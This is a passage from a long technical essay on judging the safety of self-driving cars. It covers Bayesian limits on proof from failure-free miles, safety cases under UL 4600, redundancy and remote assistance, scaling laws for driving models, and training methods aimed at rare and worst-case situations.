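Strigini and Bev Littlewood had approached the problem from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how far a failure-free run should change an assessor's beliefs about the future. Suppose the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

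chance of no failure in the next *s* hours = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If a system has run without failure so far, its chance of getting through another period of the same length without failing is one half. For a period ten times as long, the chance is 9%. To be 95% sure that the system will get through a given period, the assessor needs a failure-free run 19 times as long as that period. The assessor can therefore conclude almost nothing about decades of service by a whole fleet from a test lasting a few months, unless there are other reasons for confidence.

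Confidence in the system's safety then depends almost entirely on those other reasons. Suppose an assessor thinks an aircraft system is equally likely to fail once in a billion hours or once in a million. After 1,000 hours of clean test flights, belief in the better rate rises from 50% to only 50.02%, because a system a thousand times worse would almost certainly have passed too. Strigini (2021) concludes that assessors have to count everything they knew before the driving started, "and even then, it may be very hard".

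### How much driving adds to earlier confidence

Including earlier knowledge in a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and an assessor who invents one may accidentally make it too optimistic. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its safety goal. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement is least favourable to the safety claim.

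In their main example, the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim to be proved is only that the car is as safe as they are. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% at a rate barely worse than the human one, where a clean run takes longest to expose it. Their result for a run without deaths can be written as

miles needed = ln(required odds / starting odds) / (claimed rate − goal rate)

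Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90%, or 9 to 1, must multiply the odds by 2.1 to reach that level, which takes 69 million miles of driving. One who starts at 10% must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure of 275 million miles without using earlier knowledge, and it corresponds to starting at about even odds.

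Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the starting figure, including simulation, verified safety subsystems and the history of comparable products. For example, an assessor could ask what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. The method's weakness is that, under the formula, anyone who starts at 95% needs no driving at all. Also, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe one.

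A recorded death greatly increases the mileage needed. With the same 90% starting confidence, showing a fatality rate 62% below the human one takes 3.88 billion miles if one death has occurred, compared with 1.15 billion under an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. Waymo would not have reached even the 69 million fatality-free miles, because it had driven about 50 million by the end of 2024 and its first fatal crash came in January 2025.

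The same method can estimate how much testing new software needs, which Waymo's pooled record leaves open. Suppose Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with Version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, B needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, B needs 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as A needed from scratch. A's record cannot show whether the update made the software less safe. Past a certain point, more miles without a death by A increase that doubt, because they make it more plausible that A was exceptionally safe and that B is worse.

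The systems engineer Les Chambers goes further on the mailing list, arguing that any change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates claims based on operating hours. A numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) suggests that old evidence keeps some value, but how much depends on the case for similarity between the old and new conditions. In the example, the software stayed the same and only the season changed. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

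### Making the argument in advance

If starting confidence matters this much, it has to be justified, and aviation justifies it through the development process. According to Rushby, DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software at the time, set 28 assurance objectives for software whose failure would do little harm and 66 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. These objectives concern whether the software correctly implements its requirements, and meeting them does not require measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

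For automated vehicles, the corresponding document is UL 4600, first published in April 2020 and now in its third edition, from 2023. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, but sets no performance criteria or pass mark, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The developer decides how to make the car safe and has to explain why the method works.

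In the case of the fallen motorcyclist, a developer might claim that the car will not run over a person lying in its lane. It could argue that the sensors detect any object of that size at a known distance, that the car never drives too fast to stop within that distance, and that a separate monitor brakes if the main software does not. The evidence would include track tests with dummies, stopping-distance calculations and checks of the monitor's code. The developer can make this argument before any car in the fleet has encountered a fallen motorcyclist, and much of it also applies to a fallen cyclist or a mattress.

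Restricting the operational design domain is the bluntest way to support a safety argument based on design, because it can quickly cut exposure to a situation to almost nothing. In November 2026, a year after Waymo opened its freeway service, California regulators barred its cars from the state's freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

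Leaving the interstates immediately removed most of the closed-lane problem. It helped much less with intersections where an officer directs traffic, because officers can be posted on any street with too little notice to map the locations in advance. Some trips will also move to surface streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians. The engineers call for such restrictions before failures occur, but this one came afterward.

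### When two channels are better than one

Whatever stays inside the domain needs another defence, and the usual one is redundancy. Suppose the main driving software fails in one of every 10,000 hazardous situations, and so does a separate emergency-braking channel. The car crashes only if both fail:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is also one in 10,000, and both channels fail together once in 100 million situations. But if the backup fails in a tenth of the situations that defeat the main software, both fail together once in 100,000 situations, a thousand times as often. If the two fail in exactly the same situations, the backup does not reduce the failure rate.

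Rare situations make shared blind spots likely. Two networks trained on data without yellow raincoats may both miss a child wearing one, however different their code. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical faults in hardware, where engineers can give each computer its own housing and power supply. Design errors come from human reasoning, and people working on the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson rejected at the 99% confidence level.

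That experiment worked because the programs failed often enough for the researchers to observe it. Butler and Finelli show why the same approach would not work for more reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the versions actually fail together once in ten million. A test lasting a century would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would think the system about 300 times more reliable than it is.

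Rushby, drawing on work with Littlewood, offers a way round the problem when one channel is very simple. Engineers might get a small monitor completely right, so he asks how likely it is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails. Whether the monitor has a fault is settled before the journey starts, so it doesn't depend on which situation later causes the main software to fail. If the assessor also assumes that a faulty monitor always fails when needed, the probability that the main channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is faulty. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 times and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the chance of both failing together is one in 100 million.

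The argument is sound, but it suits reactors better than cars. A faultless monitor has to meet the right requirements, and Rushby regards wrong requirements as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. A reactor monitor can compare a temperature with a limit, but a car's monitor has to detect obstacles, and if it uses machine learning, the claim that it might be perfect is not credible. Zhao and colleagues think that simple subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could perhaps work without machine learning. However, these would tend to stop the car too often. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs money, but an unnecessary stop in traffic can cause a crash.

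Assessors therefore need to know how often a monitor misses danger and how often it intervenes for no reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that logs which combine the two errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Recording the errors separately takes work because, once a monitor has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it in simulation, without being sure that the model is right.

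### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies also use people as a backup, since they do not share the software's blind spots. Remote staff in an operations centre can advise or direct a car that cannot interpret a scene. Koopman regards this as the industry's tacit admission that training will not cover every edge case. He thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without remote assistance, except in very constrained conditions.

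He sets four conditions for it to work. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may require reviewing what happened before the call, such as whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Finally, the company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often can't catch them. For example, if it requests help to determine whether a light is red, it can't detect a wrong answer.

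Everything else depends on the car asking, because

share of failures prevented = share in which the car asks × share that the assistant then resolves in time

If a car requests help in 90% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong, and remote assistants resolve 95% of those, remote assistance prevents 85.5% of the failures. Even if assistants resolved every request, the figure would rise only to 90%. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in the unfamiliar cases where they should request help, and that engineers are far from solving this. A car that mistakes a construction worker's stop sign for a fixed one classifies the scene as an ordinary junction, so nothing triggers a request for help.

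Remote assistance is too slow for many of the most dangerous situations. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 130 metres in ten seconds. Remote assistance can help when the car can safely wait, such as at a blocked lane or a confusing roadworks layout, but not when a child steps out from between parked cars.

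A shared pool of assistants also makes failures in different cars dependent on one another again. During a power cut, every car that meets a dark traffic light may ask for help at the same moment, and a company that staffs for an average day will leave most of them waiting. Koopman wants operators to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they happen.

### When the argument rests on assumptions

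Critics can apply much of this reasoning to design arguments too. If no feasible test can show a failure rate of one in a billion, it is hard to see how a written argument about the design can. Rushby himself asks why eight additional assurance objectives should lower the assumed failure rate of aircraft software from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and why one more should lower it to 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini likewise judged claims of 10⁻⁹ implausible given the evidence offered for them.

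Outsiders may find a car company's safety case harder to check than a crash count. Under UL 4600, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team can do the substantive technical assessment itself. The company does not have to publish any of it, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A developer could base a well-organised argument on a guess about how often its cars detect their own uncertainty, and a reader would see only the report that the case conforms to the standard.

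Defenders reply that an assumption can be tested once it is written down, often long before it contributes to a crash. UL 4600 provides for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. Suppose a developer claims that when its cars cannot interpret a scene where someone is directing traffic, they request help at least 99% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, 300 such scenes without a missed request would support the claim with 95% confidence. A large fleet might collect those in weeks, and the company could learn of a problem from one month of poor results, before anyone was hurt.

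The indicators have to stay linked to the safety argument as the software changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that evidence from design and evidence from operation often end up in separate documents that engineers struggle to keep consistent. Linking the two kinds of evidence would address much of the complaint about untested assumptions, provided the fleet tests each assumption often enough to measure whether it holds.

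The assumption that the backup works when the main software fails does not meet that condition. To confirm that the backup fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the situations where the main channel fails, engineers would need to see it handle about 30,000 of those situations without a failure. The main channel in the example fails only once in 10,000 hazards, so the fleet would have to meet about 300 million hazards to produce that many. Unless the backup is simple enough for Rushby's argument to apply, its independence remains a matter of engineering judgement.

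## The view that more data and larger models will cover the rare cases

A backup matters less if the main software rarely fails, and many developers expect to achieve that reliability by training larger models on more driving data. They usually favour end-to-end models, which learn the whole task of turning camera images into a path for the car. Older systems divide the task among separate modules that detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. With an end-to-end model, engineers do not have to list every situation and write a rule for each one.

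Supporters expect a large fleet to record uncommon situations. For situations no car in the fleet has encountered, they rely on pretraining, in which a model first learns from huge collections of images and text that have little to do with driving. A model that has seen pictures of kangaroos may recognise one on the road. A model that can describe a scene in words may also be able to work out what to do when familiar things appear in a new combination. NVIDIA, which makes computers for cars and releases driving models that other companies can build on, describes such models as solving complex problems step by step.

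### What a fleet collects

An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and a carmaker that could record 1% of those miles would collect over 3,000 such events annually.

Developers then have to find those events among millions of hours of uneventful video. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this search in *nuReasoning*. They cut driving logs from the robotaxi developer Motional into 30-second clips and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10. A strange object counted only if it changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as rare or challenging. This produced 20,000 shorter clips, about 105 hours in total. Because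 the experts reviewed only the higher-scoring clips, they could catch Gemini's false alarms but not the rare events it had scored too low.

### What happens as driving models grow

The loss of a language model falls predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of driving models. The Waymo team used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human drivers. Each model took five seconds of a perception system's record of road users, lanes and traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models were not fully end-to-end, because they started from this record instead of camera images.

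The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets. With *C* for the budget, they found that the best balance between size and data was

best model size ∝ *C*^0.63 and best number of examples ∝ *C*^0.44

With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing budget, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The researchers suspect this is partly because so much driving is going straight, so a model has to see a lot of driving to learn anything less common. This suits a company with a large fleet, which can collect that data, and small models also run quickly in a car.

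They then let the models drive in simulation, in a closed-loop test where each action changes what the car encounters next. An open-loop test only compares a predicted path with what the human driver did. A model failed a 30-second scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell steadily as training used more computing power. This is strong evidence for the view because scale improved the driving itself, not only the predictions. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), a smaller study on Waymo's public data, also found that larger models did better when they had enough data.

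But the failure count treats a collision the same as an overcautious wait, and it does not separate rare scenarios from common ones. The dataset is also small for studying rare harm. It covers 5.6 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.06 deaths. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would more likely than not be missing from it.

The curves also seem to be approaching a floor. They fitted both the loss and the failure count better when Baniodeh and colleagues added a constant that more computing power would not remove. Some of the floor under the loss must come from real unpredictability, since nobody can be sure whether the driver ahead will turn left or right. The researchers suspect that their limited dataset, overlapping examples and basic perception data also contribute. More varied driving data could lower that part of the floor, and observing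 other road users might supply it. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the path of Waymo's own car, and ten miles of watching others were about as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations.

### Models that reason in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine all of these ideas. They are vision-language-action models, which take in images and output text and a path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a model pretrained on images and text, then trained it on driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, drawn from an 80,000-hour dataset. They then trained it on 700,000 clips with written explanations linking what is visible to what the driver did, such as slowing for a stop sign because another car got there first.

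To score a model, the team had it propose six paths and measured the average distance between the human's path and the closest of the six. On ordinary held-out clips, learning from explanations cut this error by 5% compared with learning from paths alone. As supporters would expect, the gain was larger on challenging clips, where the error fell by 12%, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres.

The closed-loop results are less clear. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the reasoning model left the road in 11% (±2 points), compared with 17% (±3 points) for the model without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error. When only encounters that were the car's fault were counted, the average distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

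Wang and colleagues also found that better explanations do not guarantee better driving. They trained a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. When they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, its grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match between the model's reasoning and its steering fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for this match raised it to 0.85. A further reward for safe paths cut close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), the next version, Alpamayo 1.5, kept the same architecture and added reinforcement learning to align its reasoning with its actions.

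The nuReasoning benchmark tests how much of the benefit comes from reasoning while driving. It scores a planned path from 0 to 100 by multiplying factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by the rest of the score, half of which depends on how closely the path matches the human driver's. Huang and colleagues trained several versions of their own model, nuVLA, and compared them with other models.

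| Model | Training on nuReasoning | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | None | 50.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | Paths only | 57.9 |
| nuVLA | Paths only | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | Paths and explained decisions | 70.9 |
| nuVLA, writing its reasoning before each plan | Paths and explained decisions | 70.2 |
| nuVLA | Paths, decisions, spatial facts and the risks of alternative actions | 73.1 |

Training on explanations clearly helped the model, but having it write them out while driving did not, and this raised the time per plan from 0.20 to 1.71 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 20 metres in the extra time. The comparison in *Alpamayo-R1* could not separate the two effects, because its reasoning model both trained on explanations and wrote them during the test. So far, there is better evidence that explanations teach a model useful things during training than that the model works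 out new situations while driving.

Alpamayo 1.5's low score is weaker evidence against pretraining than it looks. The model avoided collisions about as well as DiffusionDrive, which had trained on the benchmark's own data, and lost most of its points because it drove differently from Motional's drivers. The tests of general-purpose models provide stronger evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions about motion correctly, but gave an object's position accurately less than 3% of the time. Broad pretraining may help a car recognise a kangaroo ahead without helping it judge how far away the kangaroo is. After training on nuReasoning, the best small model located objects correctly 52% of the time, though it still almost never predicted another road user's path to within a metre.

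NVIDIA has since developed both a larger and a smaller model. NVIDIA (2026) announced the larger one, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June. Its language backbone has 32 billion parameters, three times as many as earlier Alpamayo models, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. NVIDIA reports that it scores 79.2 on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes. The 7-billion-parameter model in the *Alpamayo-R1* study scored 66.2. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (NVIDIA, 2026) introduces a 2-billion-parameter version for use inside a car. This version writes out its reasoning only when needed and plans a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. Training in closed-loop simulation improved its driving by 48.9%, a gain that did not come from collecting more human driving data.

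Scale is not the only thing that matters. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with 68 million parameters that beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. It trained for less than a day on about 1,800 hours of public data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. About seven of the 1,800 hours were the simulator's own training scenes, which may have helped. KE:SAI attributes much of the difficulty in driving to shortcuts. Most recorded driving carries on at the same speed, so a model can score well by assuming that it always will, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Another 80,000 hours of routine driving would mostly reinforce this shortcut. KE:SAI instead withheld the car's speed until the model had learned to interpret the scene.

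### Why a model should learn what it has seen once

A fleet of any size will collect data that includes many situations only once. Statisticians have traditionally warned against fitting such examples closely, because a single odd case may be a fluke. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data is heavy-tailed, failing to fit these examples closely can increase a model's error on new data.

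He treats the data as a mixture of many kinds of example, some common and most rare. The model does not know how common each kind is and often cannot guess the right label for a kind it has never seen. Suppose it trains on *n* examples and meets one kind exactly once. That kind may be so rare that it will never matter again. But it may also make up about 1/*n* of all cases, in which case it is quite likely to come back. One example cannot settle which is true, so the model has to learn them all. Feldman's bound is

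extra error ≥ τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once.

In his example there are 50,000 kinds, the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and the model trains on 50,000 examples. About 17% of those examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is 0.47/50,000. A model that guessed among ten labels for these single examples would get nine-tenths of them wrong, which would add about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) to its error.

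Even the best possible model has an error of about 15% here. There is about a 17% chance that the next example is of a kind missing from the training data, in which case the model can only guess.

Feldman's result supports using larger models, because anything that limits memorisation, including compressing a model, tends to reduce accuracy most in rare groups. This is a concern for developers who have to shrink a model to fit in a car, and average scores may not show the loss. The result also supports collecting more data, since only data or related knowledge can reduce the 15%. But it describes what a good model must learn, and does not guarantee that a model will learn it through ordinary training.

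### How common driving can drown out a rare case

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that models learn rare cases very slowly under ordinary training. They lead Mobileye, which sells a rival approach to automated driving, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their derivation is short enough for readers to check.

They imagine a simple network trained on data in which 90% of the examples show one common situation with two equally correct answers. A driver behind a parked van, for example, might pass it or wait, but the recording contains only the choice that driver made. The other 10% of the examples are many rare cases, each with a single correct answer. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting its weights slightly after every example.

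A rare case with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same, correct direction, so the signal grows as *pT*.

The common situation pushes the weights one way when the driver passed and the other way when the driver waited. These pushes average out to zero, but they do not cancel exactly. Like the gap between heads and tails in repeated coin tosses, the leftover drift grows as the square root of *T*. It is also spread over the *d* dimensions in which the examples vary, so only about 1/√*d* of each push affects the weight in question. The noise grows as √(*T*/*d*), and

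signal / noise = *pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

To learn the case reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, which requires

*T* ≳ 1 / (*d* × *p*²)

A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much training. With *d* = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, a one-in-a-million case takes a billion steps, during which it appears a thousand times. A case as rare as the fallen motorcyclist in the first section, at one in 100 million, takes ten trillion steps and appears 100,000 times.

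The next step is to add up all the rare cases. Suppose the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−β), known as a Zipf distribution, where a β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. If the network has learned every case down to rank *i*, its remaining error ε is the total share of the cases beyond it, which is proportional to *i*^(1−β). At that rank, *p* is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this into the requirement for *T* and solving for ε gives

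ε ∝ *T*^(−(β−1)/(2β))

At β = 2, the error falls as *T*^−0.25. At β = 1.25, it falls as *T*^−0.1.

Without the noise, the network would only need to see each case about once, so *T* would be proportional to 1/*p* instead of 1/*p*². The error would then fall as *T*^(−(β−1)/β), or *T*^−0.2 at β = 1.25. The heavy tail alone therefore lowers the exponent from 1, its value in classical learning theory, to 0.2, and the noise halves it to 0.1. Halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow for a given improvement.

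| Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| *T*^−1 (classical theory) | 2 times as much | 100 times |
| *T*^−0.2 (heavy tail, no noise) | 32 times | 10 billion times |
| *T*^−0.1 (heavy tail and noise) | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

### Do the assumptions fit driving?

The part of the problem due to noise comes from the training method, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the problem as an information-theoretic limit. The rare cases in their example have fixed answers, so a learner that stored each one the first time it appeared, as Feldman recommends, would achieve the 0.2 exponent on the same data. Their ideal network also avoids the noise, because it has separate hidden units for the rare cases. These units switch off when the common situation appears, so they receive no updates from it. Random drift is therefore a reasonable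 description of early training, before the network has separated the rare cases from the common situation, but not necessarily of the whole process.

Training in practice also differs from the plain method used in the derivation. Waymo's scaling study used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Developers can also leave out routine scenes or focus training on rare ones, as Mobileye does with what it calls scenario boosting. In the nuReasoning experiments, a nuVLA model scored 65.0 on the rare clips when trained on rare clips, and 52.6 when trained on NAVSIM, a collection not selected for rare cases. Differences in sensors and scoring may explain some of that gap.

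The network in the derivation has one hidden layer, while real driving models have many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but do not prove, that depth makes the problem worse because noise compounds from layer to layer. Depth may also help by letting the network apply what it has learned from other cases to rare ones.

The derivation differs most from real driving in how it handles that sharing. It treats every rare case as unrelated to the others, with its own arbitrary answer, so training on a fallen motorcyclist doesn't help the network handle a fallen cyclist. On the road, most such cases have the same answer, which is to avoid hitting the person. Suppose a thousand kinds of obstacle each appear once in 100 million scenes, and the network can learn one feature that they all share. Together they act like a single case that appears once in 100,000 scenes, and the required training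 falls by a factor of a million. Pretraining should help most with cases like these and least where similar scenes call for different actions, as with the stop sign held by a construction worker.

The comparison with language models has a more basic problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that under the "Chinchilla law", error falls with the number of examples with an exponent below 0.1. The law comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens (short pieces of text), they fitted

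loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The exponent for data is 0.28. At that rate, cutting the reducible error a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, which is still enormous but far less than 10²⁰ times. The figure below 0.1 is closer to the exponent of about 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported for data after fitting the whole loss without a constant. The whole loss also falls slowly in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula because the constant of 1.69 never shrinks, but that constant represents the unpredictability of text, which more training could not be expected to remove.

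Neither exponent is a failure rate. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next, and a driving model's loss works similarly. If two manoeuvres are equally safe, a model that gives each a 50% chance will have a substantial loss however well it drives. Errors in predicted paths are also hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues increased their training data from 100,000 to 500,000 clips, the error fell by 13%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. Going from 500,000 to 2 million clips cut it by only another 0.7%. More data may have stopped helping, but the team kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained less on each clip. The remaining error may also have come mostly from drivers making different but equally good choices.

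The heavy tail would be a problem even without noise. Suppose Waymo could train on every mile it drives and learn each kind of case from one example. At β = 1.25, halving the share of cases it has not learned would take 32 times its 271 million miles, or about 42 more years at its 2026 pace. At β = 2, it would take four times the mileage, or about four more years. None of these studies measures β for driving, and the mileage needed also depends on how much learning one rare case helps a model handle others.

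## The view that training must target the worst cases

Adding data improves performance on rare cases only slowly, so supporters of worst-case training would stop weighting situations by frequency. They want training to concentrate on the situations the model currently handles worst, even if those appear once in a million scenes.

### From the average to the maximum

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler contrast the average loss with the maximal loss, which is the loss on whichever training example the model handles worst:

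maximal loss = max(loss₁, loss₂, …, loss*ₘ*)

The maximal loss is never smaller than the average, so a limit on it is a stronger guarantee than the same limit on the average. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A maximal loss below 1 means the model gets every training example right, while an average loss below 1 means only that it gets at least one right.

As the first section showed, a model can have a low average error and still fail on most of a rare class. If the class makes up a share *p* of the data, an average error below ε allows an error rate on the class of anything up to

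ε / *p*

If a class's share of the examples, *p*, is smaller than the model's average error, ε, the model can fail on every example in the class. Pedestrians make up 0.1% of the examples, so to guarantee a failure rate below 1% on them, the developer would have to get the average error below one in 100,000. The same guarantee for the fallen motorcyclist, who appears in one in 100 million scenes, would require an average error below one in 10 billion.

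Developers still have sensible reasons to minimize the average loss. They can reduce it in small steps, each computed from a few examples, whereas finding the maximum loss seems to require checking the whole training set at every step. Extra accuracy on the training set may not carry over to new data, and a single mislabelled example can determine the maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler try to answer all three objections.

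### A game between two players

They treat training as a game. One player, the picker, decides how much weight each example gets, and the other, the learner, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss:

min over models of max over weights (weight₁ × loss₁ + … + weight*ₘ* × loss*ₘ*), where the weights add up to 1

The picker does best by putting all the weight on the example with the highest loss, so a learner that does well against the best possible picker has a low maximal loss.

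Their algorithm, Focused Online Learning (FOL), plays this game one example at a time. Every example starts with the same weight. Half of the time, FOL draws an example completely at random, so that it never ignores any for long. The rest of the time, it draws examples in proportion to their weights. The learner takes an ordinary training step on the example, and the picker then multiplies the example's weight by

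e^(η × loss / probability of drawing it)

where η sets how fast the weights change. At the recommended setting, a wrong answer on the first draw raises an example's weight by about 65%, and a right answer leaves it unchanged. Examples that the model keeps getting wrong therefore come up more and more often. Storing the weights in a tree makes each update cheap. With a million examples, it takes about 20 operations, not a million.

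The speed advantage is largest when the data contains a shortcut. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler construct a problem with a strong feature that gives the right answer in all but a small share ε of cases, and a weak feature, of strength α, that is always right. Ordinary training needs on the order of 1/(αε) steps to get its error below ε, while FOL needs about 1/α + 1/ε. If α and ε are both 0.001, ordinary training needs a million steps and FOL needs a few thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

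### When a few rare examples are enough

Fitting the rare training examples is only useful if the model then handles new rare ones. In face detection, for example, typical images teach a model that faces are oval and have eyes, a nose and a mouth. They don't teach it what to do with an oval watermelon that has two dark spots, because such images hardly ever appear. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, who give this example, describe the data as a mixture of two distributions, one of typical examples and one of rare examples, with the rare ones making up a small share λ. They aim for an error below ε on each distribution separately.

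By the usual rule of thumb, the number of rare examples needed is about *V*/ε, where *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the model could represent. They prove that far fewer can be enough, because the typical examples have already eliminated most of the rules. Let *V*′ be the VC dimension of the rules that remain, and suppose that each of these has an error on the rare distribution that is either below ε or above some larger number *c*. Leaving out constants and a term for the desired confidence, the number of rare examples needed is then about

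*V*′ × ln(1/*c*) / *c*

The number of rare examples needed no longer depends on the target ε. Suppose *V* is 1,000 and ε is 0.1%. Under the rule of thumb, training would need a million rare examples. But if the only remaining doubt is which of four features a face must have, *V*′ is 4. If each missing feature also accounts for at least an eighth of the rare images, *c* is 1/8, and about 70 rare examples are enough.

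By this result, 70 pictures of fallen motorcyclists could be enough, but that depends on the gap between ε and *c*. A model might learn to recognise all fallen riders except those in dark clothing at night. If those are 0.5% of fallen riders, *c* can be no larger than 0.005, and the same formula gives a requirement of over 4,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that training finds a model with no errors on the training set, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give this as their reason for minimising the maximum loss.

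### The face-detection experiment

The test of FOL used about 32,000 image patches that contained faces and 250,000 that did not. Both methods trained the same small network, which had 710,642 parameters.

| | Ordinary training | FOL |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 14,000 | about 30 |
| Error on the training set | 0.13% | 0% |
| Error on the test set | 0.35% | 0.14% (after 27 passes) |

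That is roughly 96 errors against 38 on a test set of about 27,000 patches. Ordinary training slowed down because it had little left to learn from most examples. At an error rate of 0.13%, the model gets only one example in 769 wrong, so such an example appears in about one of every twelve batches of 64. About half the examples in each FOL batch were useful.

However, the data was unusually clean. Before the comparison, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler trained a network in the ordinary way and removed every patch it got wrong, which left 28,000 faces and 246,000 other patches. This ensured that a perfect solution existed, as their theory requires, but it also removed about 8,000 of the hardest patches, nearly 3% of the total, from both the training and test sets. Some were presumably mislabelled, but others may have been the rare faces that worst-case training is supposed to help with. The experiment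 shows that FOL can fit clean data much faster, but not how it handles the errors and ambiguities of a real driving dataset.

### Reweighting and robust optimisation

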